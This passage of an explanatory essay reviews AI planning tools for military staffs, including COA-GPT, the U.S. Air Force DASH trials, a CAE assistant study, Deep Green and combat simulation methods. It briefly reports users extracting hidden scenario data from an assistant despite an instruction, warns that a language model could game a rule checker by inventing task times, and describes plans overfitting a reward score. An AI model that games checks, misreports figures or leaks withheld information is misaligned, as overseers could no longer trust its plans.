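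COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than the other methods did. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this is because it gave each unit only one order, at the start, while the expert and the learning programs kept adjusting. The expert had the fewest friendly losses and inflicted the most on the enemy.

The near-human score reflects the work of both the model and its human advisers. To keep the comparison consistent, the researchers gave the model the same two comments every time. One told it to send both friendly aviation units against the enemy's aviation. The other told it to leave one bridge to the scout and split most of the remaining force into two groups, one for each enemy artillery unit. Both comments were good tactical advice from people who knew the scenario.

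The enemy was also unusually easy to plan against. The game's standard software moved the enemy units to fixed positions at three crossings, where they fired at anything in range, and one aviation unit flew the same patrol throughout. COA-GPT had the locations of all of them. The colonel's staff at the river doesn't have that information, and even with it they would still have to worry about the reserve two hours away.

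The test does support a claim about flexibility. The model had never trained on TigerClaw, and a new map would have required only a new description, an advantage over training through 112,000 practice battles. A group led by the simulation company CAE later chose OpenAI's models for its planning assistant partly because of the COA-GPT results. COA-GPT has also drawn criticism. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process: The Forgotten Lessons on the Nature of War* (Gallitelli, 2025), a study by an Italian Army major, gives it particular attention.

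Goecks and Waytowich themselves wanted to move on to an enemy with intentions and a strategy. A current language model would probably score higher on TigerClaw, but a commander would not learn much from a higher score against an enemy that mostly stays put.

### Checking the model's plan against rules

Language models sometimes describe forces that do not exist. Price, Coutino and colleagues built and tested an assistant for CAE whose list of available forces showed only one armed unit. When a user asked whether more could help, the assistant replied that additional armed units were available. Their paper, *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (2025), recommends checking such output against scenario rules, doctrine and physical facts such as unit locations.

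That suggests a hybrid design, in which a language model proposes a plan and a rule-based planner checks it. The planner is a conventional program that applies rules written by experts. It won't produce an inventive plan, but it can reliably count bridges and add up hours, and it can show which rule a plan broke. Park and colleagues propose an architecture that combines rules with learned models for much the same reason, though they note that public evaluations of complete planning systems are scarce.

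Suppose the brigade's staff has such a hybrid. The language model receives the division's order, the colonel's intent and the running estimates. The planner has the deadline of six in the morning, a list of the brigade's equipment and a set of standard times: three hours to lay the floating bridge, 45 minutes for a battalion to cross it, an hour for the six-kilometre night march to the town and another hour to seize the road bridge.

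1. **The model proposes a plan.** It suggests laying floating bridges north and south of the town at the same time, so that the enemy reserve has to guess which one matters.
2. **The planner checks equipment.** The brigade has one floating bridge, so the planner rejects the plan and sends the reason back.
3. **The model revises the plan.** The real bridge goes to the north. In the south, a few boats and a lot of smoke will imitate a crossing. The engineers start at midnight.
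4. **The planner checks time.** The bridge is ready at three, two battalions are across by half past four, they reach the town at half past five and they hold the road bridge at half past six. The plan is half an hour late.
5. **The model changes the start to ten at night.** The operation now ends at half past four, with an hour and a half to spare.
6. **The planner checks the artillery.** One battery will be out of range of the northern site at ten, so the model adds an order for it to move at eight. The plan passes.

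This is a variation on Upstream, the staff's own plan, with a deception added. The software produced it in perhaps a minute, and the colonel can see each correction. The plan now satisfies every rule that somebody entered. But the three-hour estimate for the floating bridge is valid only if nobody is shelling the engineers, and if no rule covers families leaving town by the northern road, the planner will accept a plan that fills that road with armoured vehicles. It also cannot check whether the smoke will deceive the enemy.

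A hybrid can also fail in a less obvious way if the language model supplies the planner's times. The easiest way to pass the fourth step is then to write that seizing the road bridge takes 20 minutes, whether or not that is true. The planner must therefore take its times from its own tables.

### The U.S. Air Force's planning trials

The U.S. Air Force has run the best-known public comparison between planning software and people, in a series of trials called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The participants are battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation, so the plans cover the next few hours rather than a whole campaign. The Air Force divides battle management into 13 functions, and each DASH in 2025 dealt with one of them. Software teams had about two weeks to build a tool. ExecutiveGov reports that in the first trial, battle managers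 went through one scenario with their usual equipment and then a similar one with the new tools.

| Trial | Job | People without the tools | Tools, or people using them |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | Decide what could be done about something on the battlefield | No public figure | About seven times faster |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Choose weapons for targets | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds |
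| DASH-3, September 2025 | Plan a whole strike or similar task | About 19 minutes, 48% viable | Under a minute; best tool 97% viable |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three jobs in sequence | One task in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six tasks in that time, by one officer's account |
| DASH, July 2026 | Recommend actions and write plans | No public figure | No public figure |

### DASH-2: fast options with subtle errors

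Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team behind the trials, gave reporters the table's DASH-2 figures in September 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The outlet calculated that the tools produced options about 400 times as fast as the staff. Claude said the tools' plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The mistakes were subtle, such as failing to allow for the right kind of sensor in particular weather. He blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in all the checks, and said people would have to confirm the plans for the foreseeable future.

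The official account is more favorable. In *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, an article for the Air Force's own public affairs service, Henley reports that the tools' accuracy was "on par with human performance" and that they produced 30 times as many options as people working alone. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Henley also reports that a single correction would have raised the share of one tool's recommendations that were valid from 70% to more than 90%, which means that 30% of them were invalid during the trial.

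The two accounts can both be true. If battle managers also make many mistakes under pressure, a tool can match their error rate and still produce plans that would fail. But at the same error rate, 30 times as many options include about 30 times as many bad ones to catch. At 70% validity, 6,000 solutions would include 1,800 that somebody ought to reject. Reviewers who don't know about sensors wouldn't notice that a plan uses the wrong one for the weather.

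The accounts also differ on what the tools produced. General Claude called the results courses of action, but Henley describes a narrower job that the Air Force calls "match effectors", which means choosing the best available weapon for a target that someone has already identified. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, based partly on a visit to the trial, supports the narrower description. When a task arrived, the tool copied it and displayed a ranked list of weapons in the area, often with reasons. One airman said the same job had taken about ten minutes without help. Captain Steven Mohan, another participant, said the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message, which he took as a sign that the Air Force should organise its data better.

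Even the speed-up is uncertain. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, told DefenseScoop that recommendations came 16 times faster, far below the figure of 400. Part of the gap arises because the higher figure counts options per minute, so all ten count when a tool lists ten, although a battle manager can use only one at a time.

### DASH-3: 97% against 48%

DASH-3 came closer to full planning. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Request for Information (RFI) for DAF Generate Battle COAs Sprint Week* (2024), written for an earlier trial of the same function, describes the task. Given a target and the weapon chosen for it, the tool must work out what other support the attack needs, then lay out a sequence of actions that gets everyone to the right place and leaves them in a sensible position afterwards. A bomber might need tankers, reconnaissance, a cyberattack and suppression of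 air defences, on several possible routes. Other problems in DASH-3 included moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship.

According to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, people typically took around 19 minutes to write courses of action, and 48% of their options were "viable and tactically valid". Software tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's options met that standard.

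The Air Force does not appear to have published its criteria for a viable plan. *The Machine Staff*, a 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks, takes "viable" to mean that a plan could work within limits such as fuel and the make-up of the force. On that reading, the figure is the percentage of a crew's plans that the force could carry out. It does not show whether those plans would beat an enemy who reacts, or how the viable plans compare with one another.

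The two percentages are also not directly comparable. Six companies and one military team built tools, and the Air Force published the best tool's score but a typical figure for people. A fairer test would compare the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew. The number of plans behind each percentage is also missing. According to the trial's solicitation, which BidNet Direct reposted, the trial would measure how many decision opportunities the teams missed and how confident the operators were. Those results would have been useful too.

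Ohlund described further differences in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers deliberately took people outside their normal training and put them under stress. Most knew air operations but also had to use space, naval and electronic warfare forces, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training. Because the trial was unclassified, they also worked with approximate data on unfamiliar systems. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, with tables of what each missile and jammer could do. Ohlund said the software, unlike the people, did not forget any of it.

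However, Ohlund said that the company behind the best tool had put all the data into a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the narrative passages. People did this skilled work before the timing began. In a war, reports would keep arriving in whatever form the senders chose, and somebody would have to keep preparing them.

Weather was also missing from the software's normal data. The simulation could not fully include it, so people added its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. This left out a difficult part of the job, working out from a forecast what will no longer be possible. General Claude's example of a subtle error in DASH-2 involved that task. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, whose squadron hosted the trials, suggested that weather might be hard to write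 code for and stressed the need to get it right.

The trial is still good evidence that software can write workable short-term plans when people have prepared the data and the limits are known, but it is weak evidence that software plans better than an experienced staff on familiar ground. Computers should be better than tired people at tracking fuel, ranges and timings across a dozen units, and the choice of the best tool probably does not explain the whole gap between 48% and 97%. Ohlund's team also saw no hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who began as a sceptic, told Henley that some of the plans were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

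### The 2026 trials

In May 2026 the Air Force linked three tools in a trial called MASH (the M stands for "multi-decision"). Henley describes them in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*: one recommends what to do about a target, another ranks the means of doing it, and a third adds the supporting forces and timings. Different companies built the tools, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task, and that with the tool it could do five or six in that time.

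A five- or sixfold gain is much smaller than 400, and more believable as a measure of what a crew gets done, since it presumably includes the time people spend reading and deciding. But it is one officer's estimate, and his team had had a week's practice by then, which would have made them faster even without the tool. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said that analysis of the data was continuing and that early trends resembled the previous results.

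When tools are linked, a mistake in an early step carries into the later ones. If software handled all 13 functions and got each right 97% of the time, with independent errors that nobody caught, only about two plans in three would be free of mistakes. Having people check the intermediate steps would raise that share but use up some of the time saved.

Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that a Space Force officer led the crew in the next DASH, in July, and that the scenarios included changes to the rules of engagement (the orders on when a force may fire) during the trial. Ohlund said that the experiments had begun to focus on game theory, the mathematics of making choices when the result also depends on an opponent's choices. That would address the largest gap in the viability score. But the official accounts of both 2026 trials give no error rates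 and no new comparison like the earlier one of 97% with 48%, so they don't show whether the plans have improved.

### An assistant that did not help

A tool can write good plans without helping its user. Price and colleagues tested for this with the CAE assistant and presented the work in 2025 at I/ITSEC, a conference on military training and simulation. Participants used a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed unit and an emergency vehicle to protect a sensitive site by a waterway. Threats, some of them false alarms, appeared on a simulated map. Participants had to send a unit to investigate each one and then send whatever would resolve it.

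The assistant consisted of three OpenAI language models. One generated an overall plan in about two minutes from the mission, the rules and some U.S. Army manuals. A faster model monitored the event log and suggested the next step within about ten seconds, and a third answered questions. Ten CAE employees, none with military experience, each played four rounds, two with the assistant and two without. Each pair consisted of an easy round with five threats and a hard one with 14. The researchers varied the order of the rounds to cancel out the effect of practice and tracked where people looked.

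Most of the suggestions seemed credible to the researchers, who did not measure their accuracy. Participants did no better with them. In the hard rounds they resolved 41% of threats with the assistant and 42% without it, and their response times did not change significantly. They investigated 67% of threats with the assistant and 84% without it, a statistically significant difference even with ten people. Price and colleagues conclude that performance was "comparable" in both conditions, but this difference favors working without the assistant.

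One reason may be that the assistant drew attention away from the simulation. Eye-tracking showed that participants spent about a fifth of their time looking at the assistant, and about a quarter less time watching the simulation than they did without it. They asked it a proper question only about once a round on average. It wrote in full sentences that took time to read, and it did not have the units' positions, so it could not work out which one was closest to a threat.

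The assistant also had access to information it should not have had. The model that wrote the overall plan had read the files that set up the scenario, and users could get the assistant to reveal what would happen next, despite an instruction not to. A real headquarters has no such files, but anyone who tests planning software in a simulation has to make sure the software cannot read them, or the plans will look much better than they are.

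The study is limited because its participants were beginners and the right answer was usually to send a suitable unit and leave it there. A harder problem might have given the assistant more to contribute. Shorter messages and data on the units' positions would remove two of the likely causes of the poor result. The remaining cause is harder to remove, since people have to look away from a fast-moving fight to read advice.

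## How a simulation tests a plan

The rule-based planner in the river example can confirm that a plan fits the time and equipment available. To find out how the enemy might disrupt the plan, a staff needs a simulation that runs through it, usually many times with different chance events.

### One run at the river

In the version of Upstream that passed the planner's checks, the engineers start laying the floating bridge north of the town at ten at night and finish at one, and two battalions are across by half past two. Boats and smoke imitate a crossing in the south.

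An operator first loads the map, the weather, and every unit's starting position, strength, fuel and ammunition. The brigade's figures come from its running estimates. The enemy's figures are partly guesses, and the operator has to turn an estimate such as "about two hours away" into an exact spot on a road.

The program then moves time forward in small steps of, say, one minute, and applies the same rules at each step. Movement rules move each unit along its route at a speed that depends on the vehicle, the ground and the light. Detection rules determine who has seen whom. Suppose an enemy drone passes over the bridging site every half hour and has a 20% chance of spotting the engineers each time. At each pass the program draws a random number between 0 and 1, and anything below 0.2 counts as a sighting. The drone makes six passes before the bridge is ready, so the chance of at least one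 sighting is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%. Somebody had to choose the 20% figure, and the colonel may never learn who. If they had chosen 10% instead, the chance of at least one sighting would be 47%.

A sighting triggers a response from the opponent model, the part of the simulation that determines what the enemy does. A simple one might have the rule "if anyone sees a bridge under construction, send the reserve". If the drone spots the engineers at eleven, the enemy tanks arrive at one, when the bridge has only just opened. If it spots them at half past midnight, the tanks arrive at half past two and meet two battalions. The opponent model also needs a rule about the smoke in the south, but that rule rests on somebody's estimate of how often such tricks work, so the simulation can't predict the enemy's reaction to the smoke any better than the planner could.

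When opposing units come within range of each other, the simulation uses combat rules to calculate the losses. The run ends when the brigade holds the road bridge, when it has lost too much to continue, or at six in the morning.

### Lanchester's square law

The best-known combat rule comes from Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer who published it during the First World War. It assumes that each side's loss rate is proportional to the other side's numbers, since twice as many guns hit twice as many targets. If A and B are the numbers on the two sides, and a and b are the rates at which one unit of each side destroys enemy units, then

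dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the fight, and the law is named for its squared terms.

Suppose 100 units fight 80 equally effective ones. The difference of the squares is 10,000 − 6,400 = 3,600, so the larger side has √3,600 = 60 units left when the smaller side is wiped out. It has lost 40 units and destroyed 80, because its advantage in numbers grows as the fight goes on. If each unit destroys one enemy unit every 20 minutes on average, the larger side loses four units in the first minute and the smaller side loses five. That leaves 96 against 75, which raises the ratio from 1.25 to 1.28, and it keeps rising.

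Better weapons or crews can make up for smaller numbers, but the result is very sensitive to how much better they are:

| Effectiveness of each unit on the smaller side | Winner of 100 against 80 | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (equal) | Larger side | 60 |
| 1.2 | Larger side | 48 |
| 1.4 | Larger side | 32 |
| 1.5 | Larger side | 20 |
| 1.6 | Smaller side | 12 |

Raising the figure for enemy gunnery from 1.5 to 1.6, about 7%, turns a victory with heavy losses into the loss of the whole force. A staff can count enemy tanks in drone images, but how well their crews shoot is much harder to estimate, and an estimate within 7% would be remarkable. A sensible staff would run the simulation for a range of values and tell the commander where victory turns into defeat, here at about 1.56.

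The law also explains why commanders try to fight an enemy one part at a time. If the 80 are split into two groups of 40 and the 100 fight one group after the other, the 100 finish with about 82 survivors instead of 60. At the river this favours the enemy, because the brigade crosses the floating bridge a part at a time.

The square law leaves out most of what happens in a battle, including the effects of terrain, ammunition shortages, reinforcements and retreat. It assumes aimed fire, with every unit able to see and hit every enemy unit at a constant rate until one side is gone. Lanchester had a different rule for fire into an area, such as shelling a wood, where a side's losses also depend on how many of its own units are there to be hit. Under that rule, 100 units fighting 80 equally effective ones finish with 20 survivors, whereas the square law gives 60.

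Agent-based models restore much of this by representing each vehicle or squad separately, with its own position, field of view, ammunition and rules of behaviour. (These agents are simpler and older than AI agents, and a dozen if-then rules may be enough for one.) A tank behind a hill doesn't fire, and a company that has lost a third of its vehicles may pull back. If a lorry breaks down on the floating bridge, everything behind it stops, even without a specific rule for traffic jams. These models need more computing and many more estimates. An agent-based model of the brigade might need thousands of numbers, compared with two rates for Lanchester's equations. A realistic display doesn't make those numbers more accurate.

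### From a thousand runs to one ranking

Since a single run may succeed by luck, the staff repeats it, say 1,000 times, with new random numbers each time. If Upstream succeeds in 600 runs, its success rate is 60%, give or take about three percentage points. That margin covers only chance variation between runs, not errors in the inputs. If the true chance of a sighting is 10% per pass and somebody entered 20%, running the simulation a million times will narrow the margin but won't correct the error.

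The staff also has to choose measures of effectiveness, the numbers that score an outcome. These invented results compare Upstream with Helicopter, the plan to land a battalion on the far bank and seize the road bridge after dark:

| Measure over 1,000 runs | Helicopter | Upstream |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the brigade holds the crossing by six | 80% (80 points) | 60% (60 points) |
| Average friendly casualties | 240 (40 points) | 120 (70 points) |
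| Average number of houses destroyed | 60 (40 points) | 20 (80 points) |
| **Score with weights of 60%, 20% and 20%** | **64** | **66** |
| **Score with weights of 70%, 15% and 15%** | **68** | **64.5** |

As in the staff's decision matrix, the winner depends on the weights. Unlike the matrix's ranks, these points reflect how large the differences between plans are, but they also depend on where each scale ends, which is easier to miss. A plan earns 100 points for no casualties and 0 points for 400. If 0 points meant 800 casualties instead, Helicopter would win by 70 to 69 with the original weights. Chance alone could also produce a two-point lead in 1,000 runs.

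As with the Swedish program's scoring, the weights are easier to judge when restated as trade-offs. With the original weights and scales, one more percentage point of success offsets 12 casualties. A colonel can say whether that is acceptable much more easily than whether a weight should be 60% or 70%. By the same calculation, one destroyed house is as bad as four casualties in the brigade. That may be reasonable if the houses stand for the people inside them, whom the simulation doesn't represent.

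A staff can avoid some of this by using the simulation to filter plans. Schubert, Moradi and colleagues (2015), in *Simulation-based decision support for evaluating operational plans*, describe a tool that tests thousands of plans against possible courses of events to find those that can achieve a desired end state. The commander can then choose among the remaining plans on other grounds, although someone still has to define the end state and decide how often a plan must reach it.

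Averages can also be misleading. Upstream's average of 120 casualties might come from many crossings with 40 casualties and a smaller number with 240, with hardly any runs near 120. A commander would rather know about the two groups, and what distinguishes them, than about the average.

### Deep Green: planning inside the simulation

DARPA's Deep Green programme, which began in 2008, tried to show this to commanders. Its manager, Colonel John Surdu, complained that most combat models favour the middle of the statistical curve, according to AFCEA's *Deep Green Helps Warriors Plan Ahead*. Surdu had served in a brigade headquarters where events often overturned a plan before anyone could carry it out. He wanted a system that kept planning throughout the operation and always simulated possible futures ahead of events.

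People were to write most of the options. According to DARPA's solicitation, quoted in Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA’s Commander’s Aid*, leaders in the field "generally do not want machine-generated courses of action". The solicitation limited early work on machine-generated options mainly to variations on human plans. The Pentagon's current Agent Network is based on nearly the opposite assumption.

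Deep Green had three main components:

- **Commander's Associate** would turn a commander's hand-drawn sketch and spoken explanation into a digital course of action, and would later present the decisions that needed making.
- **Blitzkrieg** was the simulation. It would play the options of all sides against each other and produce many different futures.
- **Crystal Ball** would control the simulation, organise the futures and compare them with reports from the battlefield.

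The futures formed a graph, a network in which each point was a task for a unit and each link led to something that might happen next, with a probability attached. If two forces ran into each other, an ordinary model might give a range of casualty figures. Blitzkrieg was supposed to treat a quick defeat, a withdrawal with the winner in pursuit, and heavy losses on both sides as separate futures, and continue simulating from each.

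DARPA also paid for a design study before the programme began. In *Deep Green Seedling Language for Investigating Myriad Eventualities (LIME)*, Goldman, Nelson and colleagues (2007) work through the case of an outnumbered Marine battalion behind a river with three bridges. Enemy tanks will reach the river in about half an hour. The battalion can defend the bank, or let part of the enemy over the southern bridges while its own main force crosses the northern one and attacks from the side.

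The enemy can attack one or more of the three bridges, which makes seven possibilities, and each attack can be rushed or carefully prepared. It is also uncertain whether the fog will lift, whether the battalion will get the air support it wants, and whether the enemy has noticed a reconnaissance company west of the river. The company's commander thinks the enemy has not noticed it, but it has. Together, these possibilities make 112 futures for each plan before any fighting starts.

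The commander would search the graph for the forks that separate good futures from disasters. The flank attack might need a minimum number of air sorties, for example, and the commander could get a firm answer about them before choosing. Goldman and colleagues also compare how the plans fail. If the defence fails, the enemy has had to fight through the whole battalion, whereas if the flank attack fails, the enemy may cross against a much smaller force. A weighted average would not show that difference unless somebody had included it as a measure of effectiveness.

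No computer of the time could simulate every branch in detail. In *A Multi Threaded and Resolution Approach to Simulated Futures Evaluation*, Pratt, Franceschini and colleagues describe how the contractor SAIC planned to vary the level of detail. The program would model individual vehicles and soldiers in near and likely futures. In less likely or more distant ones, it would model whole units and calculate their losses with Lanchester-type equations. For the rest, it would use a model that Pratt and colleagues compare to the board game *Risk*. At each fork, the program would copy the running simulation so that it calculated the shared past only once.

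This uses the computer efficiently, but it treats unlikely disasters the most crudely. Pratt and colleagues accept that some improbable futures are severe enough to need attention. They also planned an extra module for cases where the models predict poorly, which would add tendencies such as running away or hiding among civilians.

### Comparing the futures with the battle

Once the fighting began, Crystal Ball would take reports from the Army's command systems and revise the probabilities. *Use of Modeling and Simulation in Time-Critical Planning/Replanning*, by two of the SAIC researchers (Pratt and Franceschini, 2009), explains the procedure in more detail. In the system it proposes, the software compares each report with the database. If the report confirms what is already there, the software only updates the database. If the information is new or contradictory, the software finds the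 parts of the graph that depend on it, reruns them and checks whether the current plan is still viable. A person then decides whether to change the plan.

Each report also has a confidence level and an expiry time. A satellite-navigation fix is more accurate than a soldier's sighting at first, but after several hours the unit could have moved too far for either to be of much use.

In the design study's battle, the battalion has chosen to defend. The enemy rushes the middle bridge, and the company there struggles to hold it. Deep Green alerts the commander that the enemy is becoming more likely to get across, and it drops futures that no longer fit what the enemy has committed to. The commander sketches four responses, including sending in the tank reserve and destroying the bridge from the air, and the software simulates each in turn.

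Goldman and colleagues consider the objection that such simulation would paralyse a commander, because for any plan a stronger enemy has a move that would ruin it. They answer that the graph also shows how to recover from such moves. This is a fair answer for moves in the graph, but an alert can only indicate which simulated future is becoming more likely. If the enemy does something that was not simulated, the closest match may be badly misleading.

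DARPA wanted Deep Green to analyse three options for each side in under 30 minutes at the end of the first year-long phase, and in three minutes by the end of the third. The agency gave SAIC $6.6 million and BAE Systems $5.2 million to develop complete systems. According to Army Technology, a small company, Adapx, received a third-phase contract for the speech and sketch interface. Army and Marine Corps organisations adopted that interface, Sketch-Thru-Plan, to prepare exercises and provide input to simulators. The forecasting parts do not appear to have entered service, and no public test results show whether they gave commanders enough warning.

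Data may have been part of Deep Green's problem. Pratt and Franceschini call it a "leap of faith" to assume that other software could reliably turn written reports into structured records. Language models can now do much of that work, so a new Deep Green would be easier to build, though it would still depend on the numbers someone supplied for the drone and the smoke.

### AI players

A language model can also play the opponent. Instead of following a fixed rule, for example sending the reserve whenever it sees a bridge, it can read a description of the situation, consider whether the bridge might be a trick and write an order. In the usual design, a physics-based simulation then calculates how fast the tanks move, what they can see and what they hit, and returns a new description to the model. In COA-GPT, a simple case, a language model gave orders to one side and StarCraft II calculated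 the results.

Each half does what the other does badly, but the connection between them can fail. The model may order a unit to a place that isn't on the map, or the description may leave out an important fact. Combining them is also slow. If a run needs 50 decisions and each takes five seconds, 1,000 runs of one plan take about 69 hours unless many run at the same time. A staff with less computing power may have to choose between a cleverer simulated enemy and more runs.

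Public descriptions of such systems, like those of Ender's Foundry, give more detail about aims than results. According to Defence Industry Europe's *Raytheon Intelligence & Space to gamify master air attack planning for USAF*, a Raytheon-led team won a contract worth up to $25 million for the Air Force Research Laboratory's Fight Tonight programme. The programme is meant to test air attack plans by playing both sides' strategies faster than real time. ITEC (2026), a military simulation conference, listed a talk in April on using AI to run a chain of command inside a simulation, which would reduce the number of human operators and make the simulation ready for course of action analysis.

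The Air Force has the most ambitious plan. It wants agents behind "every entity" that would respond to events in real time and could play against each other, against people or alongside them. Losey's account of Niewood's talk, given a year after the request, includes intentions but no results from games of this kind.

Niewood said that the Air Force doesn't really know how to put the fog of war into a game, even for its own side, and that AI personas of commanders and operators might help. The run at the river has this gap, since every friendly unit knows where it is and receives every order. A persona could misread a message or hesitate, as a tired battalion commander might. At the same event, the retired general David Deptula suggested that simulated decision-makers would be especially useful for China, which has not recently fought a major regional war that Americans could observe. But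 without such a war, there is also little evidence to check a simulated Chinese commander against.

### Global 21: when the simulation needs an answer

The U.S. Naval War College's Global 21 game combined detailed simulation with many human players. More than 700 people took part over nine 20-hour days, in support of the commander of the U.S. Pacific Fleet. Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, writing from the college's perspective, call it the largest and most sophisticated wargame in the college's history.

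The college's games normally run in turns. Players write orders, adjudicators work out the results, usually overnight, and the players return to a new situation. For Global 21, the college added a set of simulation tools called Virtual Wizard, which helped determine whether each side could find and track some of the ships at sea.

Simulations of this sort need far more detail than a fleet commander's orders contain, such as a ship's exact course and speed or the number of missiles in a salvo. They can also need new decisions partway through a run. Stopping the game so that adjudicators can ask the players disrupts the turn structure, but if the adjudicators make up the missing details and decisions themselves, the players lose control of their own forces.

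The college solved this by having a few players on each side serve as a "Battle Watch". They followed the fighting minute by minute and made tactical decisions within the orders their side had already submitted. This is close to mission command, with the Battle Watch as the trusted subordinates. But it made the results harder to interpret, because analysts had to separate the commanders' decisions from those of the Battle Watch. If a fleet survives because one alert officer turned a ship in time, the plan deserves less of the credit. A simulation of the colonel's plan has the same problem whenever software fills in details the plan leaves open.

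Compton and colleagues warn that designers can end up fitting the game to the tools. If a model takes an hour to run, designers may build the turns around that hour, and if it accepts only certain kinds of data, they may have to squeeze the players' decisions into that form. The new tools also required more staff, specialists, computers and space. This weakens the hope that software will shrink the headquarters, at least while simulations need this much human help.

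People made the decisions for both sides in Global 21, and AI helped with the analysis. MAGE, a system developed by the Air Force Wargaming Institute, searched the game's data for important findings, which analysts compared with their own. Compton and colleagues conclude that such tools are improving but cannot yet handle the complexity of a wargame. The tools had difficulty identifying which individual decisions mattered and combining information from different sources. Better models might have done more, but the college could use only those available on its secure network.

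## Why a plan that wins in simulation can fail in war

Upstream held the crossing in 60% of its simulated runs, but the colonel needs to know how likely it is to hold the real crossing. The two figures can differ because somebody entered a wrong number, the model omits something important, the real enemy behaves differently from the simulated one, or the enemy has deceived the brigade's sensors. Picking the best-scoring plan out of many adds a further error, which grows with the number of plans.

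### Wrong numbers

The simulation gives the enemy drone a 20% chance of spotting the engineers on each pass. A staff could improve on that guess by flying a similar drone over its own engineers in training and counting the sightings. But peacetime measurements tend to overstate how well equipment will work in war. Gallitelli cites a rule from the naval writer Wayne Hughes that weapons achieve less in battle than earlier tests led people to expect. Detailed combat models can also overstate the damage weapons do. Davis and Blumenthal (1991) complain in *The Base of Sand Problem* that such models often predicted losses far higher than any in the historical record.

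The staff can also run the simulation with a range of values, which works well for one or two doubtful numbers. Twenty such numbers, each set to low, middle or high, give about 3.5 billion combinations, so somebody has to guess which ones matter. Adding detail to the model makes this harder. Davis and Blumenthal found that the organisations paying for models usually wanted more detail whether or not a study needed it, and each addition brought more numbers that nobody knew.

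### What the model leaves out

Running a simulation with a range of values tests only the factors included in the model. The model of the river crossing leaves out the possibility that a company will refuse to get into the boats, that fog will come down, or that a minister will forbid shelling near the town.

Gallitelli's main historical warning is about Robert McNamara, the U.S. defense secretary from 1961 to 1968, who brought quantitative management methods from Ford. In Vietnam, captured ground meant little, so the number of enemy dead became a measure of progress. The count did not show how determined the Viet Cong were to keep fighting, and units exaggerated it to please their superiors. A later study by General Douglas Kinnard found that only 2% of American commanders thought the body count was an effective measure.

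Gallitelli sees the same danger in COA-GPT, the language-model planner that earned ten points for each enemy unit destroyed. A plan that goes around the enemy and makes it withdraw could score worse than a bloody frontal attack. He calls this "tactical overfitting", when plans fit the simulated world perfectly but do not transfer to the real one. The comparison with Vietnam is a fair warning about what such a score rewards, but it is less fair as a judgement on COA-GPT, which was an early experiment and was not used to run a war.

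One remedy is to include the missing factors, even crudely. Trevor Dupuy, a retired U.S. Army colonel and historian, did this in his Quantified Judgment Model. In outline, he multiplied a force's strength by factors for its circumstances, such as terrain and surprise, and then by a number for the quality of its troops. If 80 units are 30% better than the 100 they face, they count as 104, which makes the smaller force slightly stronger. The factors in Gallitelli's account of the model include luck and friction, Clausewitz's word for the countless small things that go wrong in war, but his summary table shows Dupuy ignoring friction.

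Davis (2010), in *Paradigm-Level Issues in M&S*, defends including "soft" factors such as morale against critics who think they make a model less rigorous. I think his argument is stronger, because leaving morale out in effect assumes that it is equal on both sides and never changes, which is itself a poor estimate.

Finding the value is harder, because nobody knows how well a battalion will fight until it fights. Gallitelli cites Ukraine's resistance in February 2022 as an example that past experience did not predict.

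### The wrong enemy

An opponent model often describes how its designers would behave in the enemy's place, which analysts call mirror-imaging. Davis and Blumenthal give an example from the Cold War, when large Western wargames capped the speed of Soviet attacks at a level Western officers found believable, although Soviet doctrine aimed for faster ones. Using several opponent models helps, but the same people usually write all of them. A stronger remedy is a human opponent who is free to do anything the real enemy could do.

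The U.S. military tested new ideas about fast, information-led warfare in Millennium Challenge 2002, an exercise that cost $250 million and involved 13,500 people. It combined live troops with 42 linked simulations in a fictional Gulf conflict set in 2007. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the enemy, called Red. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) gives the most balanced account, based on interviews with most of the senior people involved.

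The American side, Blue, opened with an ultimatum that ended in a demand for surrender. Van Riper concluded that an attack was coming and struck first. He fired missiles from the shore, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft that kept radio silence, while speedboats full of explosives rushed the fleet. Within about ten minutes Red had sunk 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier. General Buck Kernan, who headed the command running the exercise, had the ships refloated so that it could continue.

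Kernan gave his reasons at a Pentagon briefing, recorded in the Department of Defense's *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). Real ships taking part had to stay in training lanes near the coast, and the software moved the simulated fleet to match them. This put the fleet within sight of the enemy's shore, where the Navy said it would never fight. The organisers had also switched off the ships' simulated self-defences, because these kept firing at commercial traffic. The sinking is therefore weak evidence that a real fleet would have been lost.

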